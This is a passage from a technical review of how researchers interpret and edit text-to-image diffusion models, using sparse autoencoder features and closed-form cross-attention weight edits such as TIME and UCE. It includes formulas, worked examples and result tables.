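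The stages weren't tested under the same conditions. For moving objects, the edit strength β was 4,000 at the early stage, 400 at the middle and 1,000 at the final, and the final stage has about 10 steps while the others have about 20. A stronger edit at the middle stage might have moved more objects, or it might only have damaged the picture, since the edits there already caused visible distortions. Trying to move objects with randomly chosen features at the same strength would also be a better control than the 25% expected by chance.

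Even the early edits needed a very large β. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that skip connections and the run with the empty prompt let information bypass the edit.

In the examples, early edits produce complete scenes, with the object in the requested quarter and other things, such as a flower, still present. The model still has most of its steps left to build the rest of the picture around the object, whereas after a late edit it has few. In one middle-stage edit, the researchers tried to move a large book to the top left. The book stayed where it was, but a teacup in the top left turned into another book. In GANs, doors likewise appeared most easily where there was already a window.

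### Removing a concept from every picture

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) use features to stop a model from drawing a chosen style or object. They trained one SAE for styles and another, in a neighbouring block, for objects. The training activations came from all 50 steps of a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on 50 artistic styles and 20 objects.

For each concept, they choose the features that are much more active in pictures with the concept than in other pictures. While the model is generating a picture, they change each chosen feature's value s as follows:

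new s = γ × μ × s, if s is above its usual average

Here μ is the feature's average value in pictures of the concept, and γ is a negative number, so the edit reverses the feature instead of just setting it to zero. The edit applies at every location and every step, which leaves less opportunity for an object to move elsewhere, as the laptop did.

A classifier then checked whether it could still recognize the removed concept and everything else in the prompts. SalUn, which retrains selected weights, had the best overall result for objects among the nine other methods:

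| Method | Concept no longer recognized | Other concepts of the same kind recognized | Concepts of the other kind recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, styles | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| SAeUron, objects | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |
| SalUn, objects | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |

Removing a style had few side effects, but removing an object made the style unrecognizable in almost a quarter of the pictures. Objects may be harder to remove because the model has to draw something in their place. The first column has the same weakness as counts of remaining tree pixels, since a badly distorted dog could count as a successful removal. Cywiński and Deja tested only removal, so their results don't show whether an object added with these features would fit its surroundings.

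A concept may also be split between several features. In *SAEmnesia*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) address this by training the SAE with labels taken from the prompts. An additional loss trains one assigned feature to be active whenever its concept is present, so that the concept can be removed by changing only that feature. They report a 9.22% improvement over SAeUron for objects and 96.67% less searching for good settings. But the SAE is less useful for discovering how the model itself divides up a scene, because it represents the chosen concepts partly as a result of the labels.

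### Features in diffusion transformers

Many newer models replace the U-Net with a transformer that keeps the same number of image patches throughout. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on FLUX.1 Schnell, a transformer with 12 billion weights.

The first sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on FLUX failed because more than 99% of their features were dead. A few directions in FLUX account for most of the variation in its activations, so the SAEs used nearly all their active features on those directions. Rescaling the activations so that each direction varied equally reduced the share of dead features to under 30%. On average, the resulting features were easier for a vision-language model to describe than neurons were. Some neurons were very clear, though, and were active over whole regions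 with a consistent meaning, much like the object units in GANs.

Shabalin and colleagues switched features on by adding them to chosen parts of the picture at a middle layer of the network. Many had the expected effect, but only if the prompt was already related to them. For example, an anime feature worked with the prompt "A cartoon" but not with "A person". Subtracting features removed only small details. The researchers suggest that a feature in a later layer has little effect if it doesn't match what the earlier layers have produced.

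As with the doors in the sky, later layers may cancel the feature, or it may lack the necessary support. Surkov and colleagues also edited FLUX, but they added the feature again after every layer from layer 18 onwards and obtained high-quality results. This repetition would counteract any cancellation by later layers. Testing both methods with the same features and prompts would show whether the repetition accounts for the difference in results.

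Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, studied another transformer, PixArt-α. The activations at a noisy early step differ greatly from those at a late one, so they adjust the SAE's input for each step:

adjusted x = x × (1 + scale) + shift

The scale and shift depend on the step. Across 28 layers, this adjustment raised the average similarity between original and reconstructed activations on new data from 0.935 to 0.944, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. Training on a random sixteenth of the image patches raised it more, to 0.962 without the adjustment and 0.964 with it.

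The *TIDE* features include shadows, distance, and parts of objects such as an eagle's beak. The researchers removed ornate details from a building and made a boy look older by changing features near the end of the network. These edits gradually change things already in the picture rather than adding new objects in unlikely places. The researchers acknowledge that the best specialized editing methods, including GANs, still produce better results.

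In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) edit the vectors that represent the prompt in Stable Diffusion 3.5. They give each concept, such as "blond hair" or "on horseback", its own ten numbers, which they learn from about 1,500 prompts. They can then add, remove or swap concepts without rewriting the prompt. Swapping brown hair for blond worked in all of the more than 50 images they tested, including those with combinations of concepts absent from the training prompts.

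Here the model receives the change before it starts generating the image, so it can fit the new hair to the person as usual. But the user can't choose where the change occurs, and other parts of the image sometimes change too.

### Following one feature from step to step

Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each step, so features from different steps can't be compared directly. They had to match features by the meanings of their labels. An SAE shared between steps avoids this problem, but each feature then has the same direction at every step.

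Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, train one SAE on the whole course of generation. They record the activations a at six steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5. After the first, they keep only the part that the previous recording doesn't predict:

r_i = a_i − (W_i a_(i−1) + b_i)

W_i and b_i are learned, and the prediction accounts for about two thirds of the variation. Subtracting the prediction lets a feature mark when a dog first appeared. Otherwise, a feature for a dog that appears at the second recording would also have to account for the dog at all the later ones.

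To test this, they changed the prompt partway through generation, for example from "cat" to "tiger", at one of four known times. They then estimated the time of the change from the five features that differed most from an unchanged run. The estimate was right in 60% of 1,160 cases. With an SAE trained on the same sequences without the subtraction, it was right 25% of the time, no better than guessing.

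Separate SAEs for each step can be better at identifying the timestep. A classifier using all the features was 63% accurate with separate SAEs and 45% accurate with the new method. But separate SAEs can't follow one feature through the whole process.

Changing the prompt shows that these features record when something changed, but not that they caused the change. Yeung and colleagues say that the causal role of individual features remains open. Their edits with groups of features worked about as well as edits with other SAEs, but they didn't test whether an object fits into an unsuitable scene.

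### How much depends on the autoencoder

A generator's units are part of the network, whereas SAE features come from a second network that researchers design and train. A different number of features, or a different limit on how many can be active, gives a different list. Surkov and colleagues measured how this affects reconstruction in the composition block of SDXL Turbo. The last column compares the original pictures with those the model draws from the reconstructed updates:

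| Features | Active at once | Variation explained | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 5 | 56.0% | 0.34 |
| 640 | 20 | 69.9% | 0.23 |
| 5,120 | 5 | 67.8% | 0.30 |
| 5,120 | 20 | 78.8% | 0.22 |

Allowing more active features improves the reconstruction but makes each location harder to interpret. *TIDE* gives a sparsity of 5% for SAEs with up to 73,728 features, which would allow about 3,700 to be active at once and makes its accurate reconstructions less surprising.

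Some features may exist only because of how the SAE works. Tinaz and colleagues found features that were active in a corner or along an edge of the picture, regardless of what the picture showed. They suggest that the SAE uses these features to reduce the remaining error when it can't find enough meaningful ones to fill its quota.

Intervention experiments partly answer this objection. If adding a feature reliably moves a dog to the top left, the feature's direction affects where the model draws dogs, even if another SAE would divide the same information differently. But the experiment doesn't show that the model itself uses this feature separately in its computation. Training several SAEs and checking which features appear in all of them would help identify those that depend least on the choice of SAE.

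Lost detail is also less serious for editing than for interpretation. Surkov and colleagues add features to the original activations, and Cywiński and Deja add the reconstruction error back after an edit, so both methods keep what the SAE can't explain. This is a drawback for deletion, because the unexplained part may contain information about an object that subtracting the object's features doesn't remove. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, SAEs with 20 active features explained only 45% to 65% of the variation in runs with the prompt.

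A removed concept can sometimes return, so its absence from test pictures doesn't prove that the model has lost the ability to draw it.

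## Editing the weights of text-to-image models

The SAE edits change a diffusion model's activations while it draws a picture. Researchers can also edit its weights, as they did with GANs, so that the change persists for later pictures. They usually edit the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the image network. For example, an edit could make the model draw blue roses whenever a prompt mentions roses without naming a colour.

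### How a word reaches the picture

Stable Diffusion 1.4 splits a prompt into at most 77 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its text encoder converts each token into a vector c of 768 numbers. The vector for "roses" also depends on the words before it, so it is different in "blue roses" than in "roses" alone.

The U-Net has 16 cross-attention layers. Each has two matrices, W_K and W_V, which turn a token's vector into a key and a value:

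k = W_K c, v = W_V c

Every location of the featuremap supplies a third vector, the query q. The layer compares q with each token's key to get weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = exp(q · k_i / √m) / Σ exp(q · k_j / √m)

Here m is the length of a key. The location then receives the weighted average of the values. If "roses" has a weight of 0.8 and "vase" has 0.2, the location receives 0.8 × v_roses + 0.2 × v_vase. The keys therefore determine where each word contributes its value.

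Attention keys and values differ from those in the memory view used for GAN rewriting, where a key is the input to a matrix and a value is its output. W_K takes the word's vector c as input and outputs the attention key, so an attention key is a *value* in the memory sense. Below, "word vector" means c, and "output" means whatever a matrix produces from it.

The inputs to W_K and W_V don't include the picture or the denoising step, so a change to either matrix applies in the same way at every location and every step.

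### The closed-form edit

Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduced a method called TIME. The user supplies two prompts, such as "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses". Let c be the vector for "roses" in the original prompt and c\* its vector in the prompt with "blue". The target is the output that the old matrix W gives for c\*:

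v\* = Wc\*

TIME then looks for a new matrix W′ that minimizes:

Σ ‖W′c_i − v_i\*‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

The sum covers the tokens that the prompts share, and λ sets how strongly to penalize changes to the weights. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to W′ is zero:

Σ (W′c_i − v_i\*)c_iᵀ + λ(W′ − W) = 0

Collecting the terms with W′ gives:

W′ = (λW + Σ v_i\*c_iᵀ)(λI + Σ c_ic_iᵀ)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix. The same formula applies to W_K and W_V in all 16 layers. For a single word, it simplifies to:

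W′ = W + (v\* − Wc)cᵀ / (λ + ‖c‖²)

This is a rank-one update, like the one that removed the watermarks, but its direction is c instead of C⁻¹c, so it isn't adjusted for other words with similar vectors. In the earlier example with text and a wall, an update along the key itself also changed the wall.

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, address this by adding a list of concepts to preserve. Their method, UCE, minimizes:

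Σ_E ‖W′c_i − v_i\*‖² + Σ_P ‖W′c_j − Wc_j‖²

E is the set of concepts to edit and P the set to preserve. The solution is:

W′ = W + [Σ_E (v_i\* − Wc_i)c_iᵀ] × [Σ_E c_ic_iᵀ + Σ_P c_jc_jᵀ]⁻¹

The sum over P serves the same purpose as C in GAN rewriting, except that the user chooses what it includes. The inverse exists only if the concepts span all 768 dimensions, so the researchers also preserve the 768 axes of the space. If P contains only these axes, suitably scaled, UCE reduces to TIME.

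### Making roses blue

Suppose each word vector has only three numbers, which encode whether it is a flower, whether it is a rose and what colour is named (1 for blue, −1 for red, 0 for none). The matrix W = (−1, 0, 2) turns the vector into one number. A positive output makes the flower blue and a negative one makes it red. "Roses" is (1, 1, 0), so its output is −1. "Blue roses" is (1, 1, 1), so its output, which is the target, is −1 + 2 = 1.

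If λ is close to zero, TIME adds (1, 1, 0) to the weights. UCE with "poppies" on the preserve list adds (0, 2, 0) instead.

| Prompt | Word vector | Before | TIME | UCE, preserving poppies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| roses | (1, 1, 0) | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| red roses | (1, 1, −1) | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| poppies | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| carnations | (1, 0.2, 0) | −1 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

"Red roses" should stay red, because the prompt names the colour. Both edits raise its output by 2, as they do for "roses", but the word "red" had already lowered it enough that it stays negative. In a real model, though, the word "red" might barely change the vector, since roses are red by default. If the third number were −0.2, the output would rise from −1.4 to 0.6, and the red roses would turn blue. Adding "red roses" to the preserve list would prevent this.

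Other flowers should keep their colours too. TIME changes the colours of poppies and carnations because they share the flower number with roses. Preserving poppies also partly protects carnations, even though carnations aren't on the list.

In Orgad and colleagues' example pictures, the edited model draws blue roses for "a vase of roses", while "a poppy field" stays red. They didn't test "red roses", but a similar check on the gender of people in various professions showed that an explicit word usually overrides the new default. After edits towards men, prompts for a female worker still gave women in 99.7% of images, down from 100%. After edits towards women, prompts for a male worker gave men in 88.4%, down from 94%.

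### How well TIME works

Orgad and colleagues built a test set of 147 edits, such as making dogs green. Each has five related prompts that should change ("a puppy") and five unrelated ones that shouldn't ("a cat"). They kept the 104 edits for which the unedited model could draw the result when asked directly. They generated 24 images per prompt and used CLIP to classify them:

| Model | Edited prompt changed | Related prompts changed | Unrelated prompts unchanged |
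|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 10.5% | 12.3% | 90.1% |
| TIME | 88.1% | 69.0% | 68.3% |
| Unedited, with the attribute in the prompt | 98.1% | 94.7% | 90.1% |

TIME takes about 0.4 seconds and changes 2.2% of the diffusion model's weights. But the score on unrelated prompts (last column) falls by almost 22 percentage points, a large side effect even for prompts chosen to be similar to the edited one. FID on ordinary captions doesn't reflect this side effect, and improved slightly from 12.67 to 12.10.

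Increasing λ protects unrelated prompts but weakens the edit. On a separate set of eight edits, raising λ from 0.1 to 100,000 increased the share of unrelated images left unchanged from 65.4% to 74.5%, but cut the success rate on related prompts from 67.8% to 33.1%. Fine-tuning the text encoder did worse than TIME. At its best setting, fine-tuning scored 57.9% on related prompts and 47.4% on unrelated ones, and took ten minutes.

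Many edits at once cause more interference. With 82 edits in the same model, TIME left only 47% of the unrelated images unchanged.

### What the preserve list adds

Gandikota and colleagues tested UCE on the gender balance of 35 professions. Their measure is 0 for an equal split and 1 if everyone has the same gender. The original model scored 0.67, TIME 0.44, TIME with a preserve list 0.31 and UCE 0.22. The preserve list accounts for a little over half of UCE's advantage over TIME. The rest comes from adjusting the strength of the edit for each profession and preserving professions once they are balanced. Two other methods, Concept Algebra and Debias-VL, scored 0.43 and 0.55.

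The researchers also erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, and generated 500 images per class. A classifier's accuracy on the erased object fell from 78.2% to 2.6% on average, while its accuracy on the other nine rose slightly, from 78.2% to 79.8%. With ESD-u, which fine-tunes everything except the cross-attention layers, the accuracies were 12.6% on the erased object and 63.2% on the others. The researchers didn't list any concepts to preserve in this test, so such a list can't explain the high accuracy on the other objects.

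To find the method's limits, Gandikota and colleagues erased more and more of 1,000 artists' styles and preserved the rest. They then measured the pictures that the model drew from everyday captions:

| Artists erased | FID | LPIPS from original pictures | Similarity to caption (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.49 | – | 31.32 |
| 1 | 14.37 | 0.05 | 31.35 |
| 50 | 15.10 | 0.22 | 31.22 |
| 100 | 15.09 | 0.30 | 30.08 |
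| 500 | 72.40 | 0.44 | 21.06 |
| 1,000 | 85.48 | 0.47 | 16.79 |

Quality holds until about 100 artists are erased and has collapsed by 500. Because the preserve list shrinks as the number of erased artists grows, the table doesn't show whether the collapse comes from erasing more artists or preserving fewer. Preserving more artists helps. When the researchers erased only ten, they had to preserve about 500 to leave artists on neither list almost unaffected.

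### Editing the text encoder instead

In *ReFACT*, Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023) apply the rank-one formula from GAN rewriting to one layer of the text encoder, estimating C from Wikipedia text. They optimize the new value to make the encoder's output for one phrase, such as "The President of the United States", similar to its output for another, such as "Joe Biden".

They compared their method with TIME on the earlier test set and on a new one with 100 edits to people's roles and the appearance of things:

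| Test set | Method | Edited prompt changed | Related prompts changed | Unrelated prompts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME's | TIME | 83.2% | 64.1% | 76.0% |
| TIME's | ReFACT | 98.2% | 88.0% | 79.2% |
| New | TIME | 52.2% | 42.7% | 75.4% |
| New | ReFACT | 93.4% | 86.8% | 95.4% |

TIME's scores on its own test set differ from those originally reported, partly because Arad and colleagues used a different version of CLIP to evaluate the results. The comparison on the new set is less fair, because TIME needs two prompts that share words and the researchers had to adapt it. When ReFACT changes one feature of a face, it can turn the person into someone else.

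### Tracing knowledge in Stable Diffusion

In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Basu, Zhao and colleagues adapted Meng and colleagues' causal tracing to Stable Diffusion. They added noise to the vector for a subject, such as "Van Gogh", then replaced one layer's activations with those from a normal run at every denoising step. They counted the layer as causal if CLIP scored the picture as matching the prompt again.

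Causal layers were scattered through the U-Net and differed between attributes. For example, the first self-attention layer could restore style but not objects, colours or actions. Most cross-attention layers restored nothing. The text encoder had only one causal state, in its first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject's name.

Tracing could miss information that several cross-attention layers supply together, because it restores one layer while the other 15 still receive the corrupted text. That information could still be easy to edit with TIME, which changes all 16 layers. This could explain why TIME and UCE succeed by editing only cross-attention layers, despite the tracing result for those layers.

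The causal layers in the U-Net are also hard to interpret. Activations from a normal run already contain part of the Van Gogh picture, so copying them can bring back the style even if the layer they come from doesn't store it. In another test, Basu and colleagues added noise to the whole prompt, and copying the activations of some layers could still restore a picture close to the original.

They checked the tracing in the text encoder by changing the output matrix of its first self-attention layer, using a formula like TIME's. This removed styles and objects and updated facts in under a second, while the same edit in the other 11 self-attention layers had no useful effect. Tracing therefore predicted where an edit would work, unlike in the language models that Hase and colleagues studied.

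ReFACT weakens this conclusion because it edits other layers of the encoder, usually the seventh or ninth, where tracing found no causal state. As with the attention heads that Wang and Veitch tested, an optimized edit can succeed where a simple one fails. Tracing may have shown where this simple edit works, but not the only place where the knowledge can be changed.

### Newer image models

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found the single causal state in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, but not in SDXL or DeepFloyd, which use other text encoders. Only about 5% of the layers in SDXL's U-Net were causal, and DeepFloyd's U-Net had no strongly causal layer.

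They therefore gave a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a prompt without the attribute, such as "a painting" instead of "Van Gogh", and gave all the other layers the full prompt. This tests whether the attribute survives without those layers, rather than whether one layer is enough to restore it, as tracing does. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two layers controlled style. In SDXL, three to five of the 70 cross-attention layers were enough for each kind of attribute. People confirmed the intended change in 92.6% of the image pairs they judged.

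Closed-form edits of these few layers worked in Stable Diffusion and SDXL but not in DeepFloyd. The edit changes the output for the last token of the subject's name. In CLIP's encoder, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so this token summarizes the name. DeepFloyd's encoder lets information flow both ways, so other tokens also describe the subject. Basu and colleagues think this is why the edit fails in DeepFloyd.

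Diffusion transformers vary even more in where they store knowledge. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025), Zarei, Basu and colleagues measured how much the words for a concept contribute to the image in each block of PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA. They then gave the highest-scoring blocks a neutral prompt to see whether the concept disappeared. SANA concentrated knowledge in a few blocks, while PixArt-α spread it more widely. In FLUX, copyrighted characters, places and celebrities depended on fewer blocks than animals did.

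Results also differed within a category. In PixArt-α, four of the 28 blocks were enough to remove about 80% of the artists' styles, but removing Van Gogh's took around 12. This fits with the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which notes that transformers can represent the same information redundantly in many components.

Zarei and colleagues used these results to choose which blocks to fine-tune, instead of using a closed-form edit. Fine-tuning five blocks of PixArt-α removed artists' styles about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, while damaging related concepts less and using roughly 30% less memory.

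FLUX poses a further problem for closed-form edits because it updates the word vectors from block to block and mixes them with information from the image. The input to a later block's matrices therefore depends on the image and the denoising step, whereas TIME assumes a fixed vector for each word. Even so, *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) applies UCE to FLUX to remove unsafe content. It leaves out UCE on SDXL because some of the images came out grey and noisy.

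*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) uses UCE and the 2024 method of Basu and colleagues as baselines because they need no retraining and work with different architectures. In *What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?* (2026), a language model writes programs that edit the same 32 matrices of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that TIME changes.

### Rules for words and rules for places

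Bau and colleagues attached each new rule to the features at a location in the image, so their horse edit adds a hat wherever the features resemble a horse's head. TIME attaches each rule to a word, so an edit to "roses" takes effect when the prompt contains that word or something with a similar vector.

TIME and a location-based edit could have different effects on objects that the prompt doesn't name. For example, a model edited to make roses blue may put roses on the table for "a romantic dinner". TIME could leave these red because the edited word isn't in the prompt, although the vector for "romantic" may be similar enough to the one for "roses" to change them slightly. A location-based edit should affect these roses too, but it might also turn roses blue when the prompt asks for red ones. Generating images with unnamed roses after each kind of edit would test whether their effects differ.

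Word-based edits are also easier to make in a diffusion model. In Stable Diffusion, the vector for "roses" stays the same throughout generation, while the features at a rose's location change at every step as the noise disappears. A location-based rule would have to match the rose's features at every step.

Relations between objects are harder to edit through words. In the kitchen GAN, Bau and colleagues reversed the effect of windows on shiny tabletops. With TIME, a user could map "a kitchen with a window" to "a kitchen with a window and a dark table". This might darken the table whenever the prompt mentions a window, but it wouldn't make the table's brightness depend on the window in the picture. If the model added a window unprompted, the table could still be bright.

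Researchers would probably have to edit the layers that pass information between locations, such as self-attention and convolutional layers, to change how one object in a picture affects another. The tests of TIME, UCE and ReFACT cover colours, styles, objects, people and professions, but not these effects between objects.

*Relation Rectification in Diffusion Model* (2024) corrects how Stable Diffusion draws relations between objects. The model can confuse a prompt with the version that swaps its two objects, such as a cup on a book and a book on a cup. An added network adjusts the word vectors so that the picture shows the relation in the right direction. This helps the model follow the prompt, but doesn't change a rule about how objects affect each other.

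The kitchen experiment could be repeated in a diffusion model. Researchers would generate pairs of kitchens from the same noise, one with a window and one without, and optimize a low-rank change to one layer so that the reflections swap. They would then test the edited model on new kitchens whose prompts mention neither windows nor light. If the tables still darkened near windows, the new rule would depend on the picture rather than the prompt.
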